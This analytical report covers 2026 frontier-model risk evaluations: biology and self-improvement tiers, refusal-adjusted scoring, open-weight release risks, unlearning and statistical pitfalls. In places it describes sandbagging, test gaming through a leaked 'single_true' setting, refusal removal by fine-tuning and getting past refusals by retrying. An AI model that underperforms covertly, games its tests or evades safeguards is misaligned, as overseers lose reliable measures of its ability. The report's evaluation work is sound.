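Defenders lose the most from the limits on Astra. At launch, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to open Daybreak Blue more widely later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. If a small company has not passed the vetting, it faces the same 2.4% completion rate as an attacker when it tries to confirm a flaw in its own software.

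In its own policy argument, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. If that is right, defenders still waiting for access are missing part of that period. But opening access quickly would mean vetting more people less carefully, and anyone admitted to Daybreak Blue can use Astra with most of its restrictions on writing exploits removed.

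## Why GPT-6 Astra's ratings for biology and self-improvement did not rise

OpenAI rated Astra Critical only for cybersecurity. In the same system card, it rated the model High for biological and chemical risk and below High for AI self-improvement, both unchanged from GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings in July.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It rates a model Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without a person. Each tier has separate tests, and Sol was already High, so only the tests for Critical could have raised Astra's rating. OpenAI runs its tests on biology, where it thinks the potential harm is greater, and also uses the results to rate chemical risk.

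### Four tests for High

OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for novices is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, especially in working out why an experiment failed. All four tests for the High rating measure this kind of knowledge with written questions.

| Test | What it measures | Indicative threshold | Astra, raw | Astra, refusal-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Diagnosing problems in virology experiments (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
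| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Correcting errors in published lab procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Knowledge that people normally gain only through practice (60 multiple-choice questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correcting errors in unpublished lab procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Three of the thresholds are estimates of the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The virology threshold comes from 36 experts, who averaged 22.1%. They had to pick every true statement, and no false ones, from a list of four to ten. Random guessing on a list of four would succeed about one time in 16. OpenAI set the ProtocolQA threshold by testing 19 scientists with doctorates, much as it had done for TroubleshootingBench. The 80% threshold for the 60-question test is the score experts would get if their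 most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer.

Astra passed three of the four biology tests, as the GPT-5.6 models had, and OpenAI again treated the model as High as a precaution. Astra passed TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures. On ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published ones, it was about nine questions short of the threshold even with refusals counted as correct. This is odd because it means that, compared with experts, Astra did better on the material it was less likely to have seen in training.

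OpenAI puts limited weight on two of the three passes, those on the 60-question test and TroubleshootingBench, and was considering retiring both tests because they might be saturated. In July, it had reported that the GPT-5.6 models scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on both, and suggested that saturation and noise might be the reason. That explanation is less convincing for TroubleshootingBench, where Sol's 48.0% was far from the maximum. Scores can level off below the maximum if some questions are ambiguous or the marking is too strict, but the models may also have stopped getting better at this skill. OpenAI was still using TroubleshootingBench at the end of October, when it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for a life-sciences model.

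### Counting refusals as correct answers

The 60-question test is the only one of the four where the refusal adjustment took Astra across the threshold. If a model answers c of n questions correctly and refuses r of them, its two scores are

raw score = c / n

refusal-adjusted score = (c + r) / n

Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, a raw score of 63.33% and ten fewer than the threshold of 48. It refused about 16 others or left its answers deliberately incomplete. Counting those as correct gives 54 out of 60, or 90%, six above the threshold.

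Astra would probably have got some of the 16 questions it refused wrong, but it needed only ten right to reach the threshold. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or about 86%, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the 16. The result therefore doesn't depend on assuming that Astra would have answered every refused question correctly, but it does assume that those questions were not much harder than the others. If Astra had guessed among the four options, it would have got about four right and stayed below the threshold.

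SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, instead leaves out refusals and calculates c / (n − r), which gives the 86% here. This method can also mislead if a model refuses a large part of a test. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its tests, yet outscored a newer model because only the questions they answered counted.

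OpenAI's adjustment gives the cautious upper estimate the company wants when it decides on a tier. The adjusted score is much less useful for comparing a model with its predecessor, because safety training alone can raise it, and a model that refused every question would score 100%.

This affected the comparison between Astra and Sol because OpenAI had trained Astra to handle dangerous biology requests more strictly. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, compared with 94.3% for Sol. In July, OpenAI had reported that Sol scored 55.5% on virology troubleshooting, 43.5% on ProtocolQA and 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench. Astra's raw scores are within about two points of these, but its adjusted score on TroubleshootingBench is 15 points higher than Sol's 48.0%. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in its reported scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

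A helpful-only version of Astra would have largely avoided the problem. OpenAI used such versions in its tests for Critical.

### Precautionary ratings since 2025

Developers have been giving precautionary ratings in biology since 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stronger set of safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In July, OpenAI gave a High rating for biology to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the company's first model in that tier, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

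Outsiders had trouble judging how strong the evidence was. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with a checklist of what a report should disclose about each chemical or biological test. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 fully or partially met at most 11 of the 23 applicable criteria for any one test.

Anthropic's evidence included a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Participants who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. But a novice with a good plan would still have to do the laboratory work.

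The randomised trial whose early results Google considered for Gemini 3 Pro tested that directly in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted physical laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, some with language models and some with only the internet. Among those with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of the others. With so few people finishing, the trial could not have detected a modest difference in how many completed all the core tasks.

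The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have slightly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

Models were already beating experts on written virology questions when this trial took place, so the written tests probably overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab. That is a reason to doubt that those models deserved a High rating, but it is weaker evidence about Astra, because Astra came out a year later and novices may have become better at using such models.

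### Four tests for Critical

OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, to see whether Astra had reached Critical. Each requires a model to predict the results of completed experiments. The new tests use unpublished data, so Astra can't have memorised the answers.

| Test | What the model has to predict | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy form working particles | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
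| SHP2 protein function | How single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | How well non-replicating stand-ins for three bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | Which mutations will appear as viruses of bacteria evolve alongside small loops of DNA | 9.40 | – | 12.58 |

Each of Astra's scores on the last three tests is the better of two results, one from the standard model and one from a helpful-only version. None reached the threshold for its test, so Astra stayed at High.

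The first test measures how well a model ranks the variants, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation to the real order. A simple open-weight protein model scores 0.288. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, so OpenAI's flagship models had made essentially no progress on this test over three releases. However, OpenAI's July description says the test had 1,000 sequences and gave the model a graphics processor, while its September description says the test had 1,100 sequences and gave the model only an ordinary processor. If Astra had less computing power than Sol, it could be somewhat better at the task despite their tied scores.

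Astra's clearest gain was on the SHP2 test, which measures how much of the variation in the results a model can explain. Astra closed a third of the gap between Sol and the threshold. But the helpful-only version scored only 0.35, so part of the gain may be noise. On the coronavirus test, the two versions of Astra scored 0.42 and 0.45, on either side of Sol's 0.43, so there is no sign of progress.

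The thresholds for Critical have a weaker basis than those for High. OpenAI set most of the High thresholds by having people answer the same questions. It calls the thresholds for the three new tests preliminary and based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the phage test, it also calculated how well a model could do if mutations seen in other runs of the experiment recurred. It chose 0.600 as the threshold for the AAV test with guidance from internal and outside experts.

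A threshold based on opinion is harder to interpret than one based on people's scores. A score of 0.60 on SHP2, unlike 31% on virology troubleshooting, doesn't correspond to any person's actual performance. OpenAI acknowledges that these thresholds are difficult to set and expects to change them.

The tests are better at ruling out Critical ability than at confirming it. In the SHP2 test, for example, the model receives about half of the measurements and has to predict the rest. This is easier than designing something new, so OpenAI reasons that a model that does badly probably has limited Critical ability. A high score would be much weaker evidence that a model has Critical ability, because the model might still fail at the harder problem.

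The bigger weakness is that all four tests concern designing something new, which is only one of five bottlenecks that a model would have to help an attacker overcome. The others are coming up with ideas, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. OpenAI identified the five with help from a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts. The tests also provide little evidence about the other way to reach Critical, which is completing the full engineering process without a person.

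A low score also supports a lower tier only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI concluded from separate experiments that it probably could not reliably tell if Astra covertly underperformed on a test.

### Two tests that OpenAI retired

OpenAI also reported Astra's results on two older tests of Critical ability before retiring them. OpenAI had begun working on replacements before it tested Astra, and Astra was far below both thresholds, so changing the tests did not affect Astra's tier.

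In the first, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one would, but OpenAI didn't tell the model that. Astra scored 0.0% and Sol 7.6%, against a threshold of 30%. OpenAI then found that some interim versions of a model had worked out that there was only one correct answer, because the name of a setting in the test software contained "single_true".

That clue could have made the test almost useless. In July, OpenAI counted a success in any of four attempts. A model that knew there was one correct answer and picked at random would be right one time in five, and its chance of success in four independent attempts would be

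1 − (4/5)^4 ≈ 59%

It would pass the threshold without knowing any biology. Astra's score of zero suggests that the final model did not benefit from the clue.

In the second test, the model designed DNA sequences for certain proteins to bind to and competed against a freely available design program. The threshold was a 90% win rate; Astra won 11.27% of the time and Sol 13.7%. Another AI program evaluated the designs, and nobody made them in a laboratory, so a model could score well by learning that program's errors. OpenAI's replacement tests use experimental results.

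### SecureBio's mixed results

SecureBio tested Astra before release with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off. It found clear gains in some areas and losses in others.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology knowledge | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Knowledge of human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
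| World-Class Biology | Highly specialised biology knowledge | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding published biological AI models from their papers | 69% | 83% |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | Getting past the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA | 72.6% | 72.8% |

The scores on the last two tests come from helpful-only versions of the models. Astra's biggest gain was on ReproBAIT, where an agent carries out a long piece of work. Astra scored 83% and Sol scored 69% on the same six tasks. Sol's score comes from a later comparison, and it had scored 85% on the test in July. Measured against that July score, Astra would look slightly worse than Sol.

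SecureBio also found that Astra was the first model it had tested to produce usable protein designs within the limits of one task. Astra also gave the first response to get full marks on the screening test, but SecureBio's experts were unsure whether it would work in practice. These results suggest that Astra improved on earlier models more in practical tasks than in answering questions, and the tests for High consist entirely of questions.

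OpenAI kept its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, at High for biology in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) again found mixed changes and no distinct step up. The model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology but lower on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

SecureBio's most important finding that time was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the classifiers off, refused only 2.1% of requests on the screening test. Earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. When on, the classifiers blocked every request, but a jailbreak might get past them. A model can therefore stay in the same tier while one of its safeguards gets much weaker.

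OpenAI also began to test some of the bottlenecks it had missed in September. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science tried to get new threat ideas from a helpful-only version of the model. They found it weak at combining known concepts into anything new. Another exercise measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could run alone, but OpenAI had no threshold for it yet. Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-6.2 Astra belonged in the Critical tier for biology, though he was not confident and worried that models might be deliberately underperforming.

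### Self-improvement

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect on research is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. No short test can measure that effect directly, so OpenAI tests parts of a researcher's job.

The most realistic test uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI regards debugging as an early sign of research ability because it often involves searching through a lot of information but does not require building new systems. In six of the tasks, the model must find misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for.

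Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. This was a meaningful improvement on Sol but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. Astra was therefore between one and nine bugs short. OpenAI noted that the model still could not solve some of the difficult problems that researchers eventually solve.

Astra did well on other research tasks, but their small scale limits what the results can show. In one, the model must speed up the training of a small language model on a single processor, and the score is the percentage of the original training time saved. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training roughly 3.6 times as fast. Astra beat Sol on this task, but OpenAI points out that tuning a small training run doesn't demonstrate the ability to plan and operate a frontier run.

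OpenAI had introduced this set of tests in July. One of the older tests was becoming saturated, and another included problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. METR also assessed Sol at that time and judged that it would not enable fully automated AI research. Full automation is a much higher bar than OpenAI's High threshold, so METR's judgment is of little use in deciding whether a model is just below High.

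OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement. It was released on 17 November, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below High, although it has the same cybersecurity and biology ratings as GPT-6.2 Astra.

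Mowshowitz had expected the new rating and praised OpenAI for admitting it. But he did not expect the company's response, which included closer monitoring and alignment checks, to be enough in the situations where it would matter most.

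## Open-weight models, from gpt-oss to Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI can monitor the use of GPT-6 Astra because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the model's parameters, which anyone can then download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and account bans all require control over access to the model. Trusted access does too, because vetting users achieves little when anyone can copy the model. The developer also can't withdraw the copies if it later discovers that the model is more dangerous than it thought.

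Refusal training stays with the model, but anyone who has the parameters can often reverse it. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it didn't need to reverse the training. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

A developer can release a closed model rated High after adding safeguards. Most of those safeguards don't work on an open-weight model, so the rating nearly determines whether the developer should publish the weights at all. The rating also has to account for the most dangerous version someone could make from the published model.

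### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it was about to publish gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a process the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch.

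An extra round of training nearly eliminated refusals without reducing the model's general ability. For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

To judge whether the modified gpt-oss could be High, OpenAI compared it with o3, a stronger closed model that it had rated below High in both areas. It also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to estimate the marginal risk, meaning how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

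The extra training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it about matched o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. That lead probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give its rivals' models the same training.

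The hacking results barely changed. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss, like o3, failed all the cyber range scenarios unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking: it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches.

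Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching source code offline, but on a live system so many failures would probably attract attention.

The argument that gpt-oss was below High therefore depends on a comparison with o3. The modified model was no better than o3 overall, and o3 was below High. The comparison is fairly careful, since gpt-oss had extra training for the tests and o3 did not. Wallace and colleagues did not assign a tier, because OpenAI also considers threat models and safeguards when assigning one, but their results contributed to the decision to publish the model.

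The "worst case" was only the worst that OpenAI managed to produce. The training sets were small and contained no real zero-days, the tools were basic, and OpenAI did not try restoring the biology texts it had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical in small steps. They thought even small open-weight models might eventually reach High.

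### How far open models trail closed ones

By July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the 32-step network attack "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

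According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the parameters of its next model for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Such a delay gives a developer time to reconsider the release and partners time to fix some flaws, but it doesn't limit what people can do with the parameters once they are public.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, improved further on earlier open models. A joint assessment by the British and American government institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not gain full control in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 on average. K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of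 these tasks.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations, such as failing to recover from setbacks or to turn partial progress into a finished attack, than to a lack of basic cybersecurity knowledge. A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed in much the same way. A developer can improve that reliability with ordinary training on long coding tasks, without any hacking material.

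### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the parameters in November. The model uses the same base as K3 but had much more reinforcement learning. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with this training. According to the paper, Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning, and to a set of security tasks within the reinforcement learning.

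Moonshot removed the security material from both stages, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with the security material included. In the test, a model gets three attempts to turn each recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel, into an attack that gives full control. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for K3 and a rival open model.

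| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 points on its predecessor. It would have gained 57.2 without the removal, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, since the released model fails 19% of the tasks and the version without the removal fails 9.5%.

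An attacker could probably make up much of that difference by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would succeed about 43% of the time on each attempt, and five attempts instead of three would raise its score to about 94%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less. But someone running a private copy has no account that a provider could suspend, and can keep trying until the computing budget runs out.

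Moonshot does not appear to have put K3.1 Pro in a risk tier; neither Maier nor Constantin mentions one. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company's release principle is instead to aim not to publish parameters that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

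According to Moonshot's figures, the removal also lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. That reduces the marginal risk of the release, but the principle refers to the frontier as a whole, so a version scoring 90.5% might also have satisfied it.

Such a principle sets no upper limit on how dangerous a published model can be. As closed models improve, Moonshot can publish increasingly dangerous models and still be behind the frontier. Wallace and colleagues warned about this gradual increase in risk. A capability threshold like OpenAI's doesn't change when a rival releases a stronger model, though OpenAI may relax its safeguards.

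Comparing the abilities of open and closed models also leaves out the safeguards around the closed ones. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to approved users, and the public version, Fable 5, was about as useful for hacking as the older Opus 4.8. An open model slightly weaker than Mythos 5 would be a large gain for an attacker who could not get into Anthropic's programme or past its classifiers.

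Moonshot's best argument is that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. K3.1 Pro would also help small companies that haven't passed OpenAI's vetting and so can barely use Astra to confirm flaws in their own code. But open weights also help attackers, who may exploit a flaw before the owners of neglected systems can fix it.

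### K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

AISI published its own results in December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers three new simulated networks with stronger security than its older ones. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. Mythos 5 was at the frontier of closed models in June, so AISI concluded that the time lag between closed and open-weight models had stayed broadly the same, while the level of ability available to everyone had risen. Less than five months passed between Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5 and Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3.1 Pro's parameters.

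One of the networks, Doing Life, represents a small company that follows basic security guidance. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that every machine on it runs real-time antivirus software. K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, the difference doesn't show that either model is better, but both can sometimes complete the attack. A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

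AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but it ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it, and K3.1 Pro refused no tasks. Moonshot's removal of hacking data had therefore reduced the model's capabilities without making it more likely to refuse.

K3.1 Pro would be hard to rate below High under OpenAI's wording. That tier covers models that automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, and a network with up-to-date basic protection seems closer to that description than the ranges OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The case for Critical is much weaker, because neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, the harder network that GPT-6 Astra took over.

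### Whether a removed ability stays removed

A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model normally and then try to remove what it learned, which researchers call unlearning. So far, unlearning has not withstood further training well. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces a method for removing hazardous knowledge with little damage to the rest of the model, but reports that, like earlier methods, it does not withstand full fine-tuning. The developer can restore most of the effect by applying the method again afterwards, which is useful for a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers. This doesn't help with a downloaded copy, because the person who retrained it has no reason to remove the knowledge again.

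Leaving material out of the training data from the start has worked better, at least in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text on dual-use biology (useful for both medicine and weapons). The resulting models kept their general abilities, did poorly on tests related to biological threats, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. A well-funded attacker could train for longer, but would first have to find or write the missing material.

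Removing only part of the biology data from a model's training set may do little to reduce its knowledge of biology. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the cut, after removing o4-mini's refusals. The two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data made no visible difference, perhaps because the remaining half contained much of the same information.

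Hacking is harder to filter out than biology. A model can't easily infer an obscure laboratory fact that was missing from its training data, but writing an exploit depends largely on understanding how programs work, which a good coding model needs anyway. This would explain why K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of the tasks. Moonshot also made its cuts in the later stages of training, so the model presumably kept whatever K3's base had already learned about security.

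These results come from biology, so they don't show how quickly someone could restore K3.1 Pro's missing hacking skill. But the materials for hacking training are less scarce, since published flaws and hacking exercises are easy to find and a program can check automatically whether an attack worked. Moonshot's 90.5% is therefore a better starting point than 81% for judging what a modified copy could do. A modified copy could score even higher, because the version that scored 90.5% learned hacking from a general mix of data, and a specialist could add security training, as OpenAI did to turn Astra into GPT-6 Cyber.

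## How comparisons with earlier models can mislead

AISI gave Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 only ten attempts each at attacking a small company's network, too few to tell which was better. Larger tests reduce the effect of chance, but adding tasks can't fix other errors, some of which exaggerate a new model's lead over its predecessor and some of which hide it.

### Chance

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, a gap of about 23 percentage points. Another 226 challenges of the same kind would have given a slightly different gap. If the tasks are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, is

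1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The two proportions are 38.1% and 15.0%, a gap of about 23 percentage points. With a sample size of 226 for each, the margin of error is about eight points, so the true gap is probably between 15 and 31 points.

Both models attempted the same 226 challenges, so comparing them task by task should give a more precise estimate of Astra's lead. If Astra solved everything that Sol solved, the range would narrow to between 17.5 and 28.5 points. But if many of the challenges are so similar that together they provide only as much information as 113 unrelated ones, the range widens to between 12 and 34 points, with Astra still clearly ahead.

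Chance matters much more for the narrow gaps that can decide a tier. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, and OpenAI's threshold apparently lay between those scores. Even if all 102 runs per model were independent, the margin of error on that three-point gap would be almost nine points. OpenAI would have needed nearly 900 independent runs per model to reduce that margin to three points.

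Whole-attack simulations are expensive, so testers run few of them. Sol completed one such simulation, "The Last Ones", in seven of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten. If the two models were equally good, nine successes would still split at least this unevenly by chance about 7% of the time.

Random variation in scores biases a comparison only if the tester selects among results. For three of its biology tests, OpenAI ran both the standard and helpful-only versions of Astra and reported the better score. If two versions are equally able and their scores vary randomly, the better score will be too high by a little over half a standard deviation on average. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing in advance which score will count. Publishing results for each task also lets outsiders judge how much chance still affects the comparison.

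### Tests that have become too easy

A saturated test, on which models score near the maximum, understates progress. A model that improves from 50% to 67% roughly doubles its odds of success on a task. A model that improves from 95% to 97.4% also roughly doubles its odds, but its score rises by less than three points. If both models score 100%, as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview did on Cybench, the test can't show whether one is more capable. The same is true if a test is so hard that both score zero.

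When models score near the top of a test, a developer can switch to harder tasks, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones, as happened when OpenAI replaced its CTF challenges. A developer can link the two tests by running both on at least one model that scores below the maximum on the old test and above the minimum on the new one.

Models with similar scores can also differ in how much they cost to run. Astra solved 99.2% of the reverse-engineering tasks in SRE-Bench within four attempts, so a successor has almost no room to score higher. But OpenAI also reported that Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol. A successor that solved the same tasks with a quarter of Astra's output tokens would be more useful to an attacker with a limited budget, even if its score were identical.

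### Measuring research ability

Saturation has been a particular problem for tests of AI research, which bear on whether a model might speed up the development of its successors. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newer model's time horizon might therefore have been barely longer than its predecessor's or more than ten times as long. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had estimated the human time instead of measuring it.

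Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans adds to the uncertainty in METR's time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included it in METR's calculation, which widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

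The time it takes for horizons to double was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR overestimates every human time by half, every model's horizon is too long by half, and the ratio between two models stays the same. Comparisons with a predecessor can therefore stay accurate despite errors that would put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. However, if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, that bias would not cancel out and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

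Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks a model can complete aren't necessarily equal advances. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

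METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Each human attempt used for comparison costs more when the task takes a person longer.

Work without a checkable answer is harder still to score. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Programs can check results in coding and mathematics, so developers train models heavily on such tasks and testers favour them. A comparison limited to these tasks will overstate progress towards automating research if models' judgment is improving more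 slowly.

### Changed tests and graders

Two scores on the same test may not be comparable if the test changed between them. Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench in July and 78.5% in September, after OpenAI adjusted the scoring to match the public leaderboard more closely and updated the software that runs the test. OpenAI described the effect as a slight increase in scores overall. Subtracting Sol's July score from Astra's 100% therefore overstates Astra's lead by five points. The repaired grader for SEC-Bench Pro caused a larger discrepancy of about eight points.

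Both changes raised scores, so using the predecessor's old figure would exaggerate the new model's lead. A stricter grader or harder tasks would understate it. Developers can avoid either error by rerunning the predecessor, or at least regrading its saved answers, as OpenAI did for Sol. Even then, the version tested may not be the one first released, because developers update models after launch. OpenAI notes that this may be true of its own comparison figures.

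Newer models also tend to be trained on more recent data, which may include the answers to older tests, as with the published flaw Astra recalled during ExploitBench. This inflates the newer model's lead unless the test uses material that neither model could have seen.

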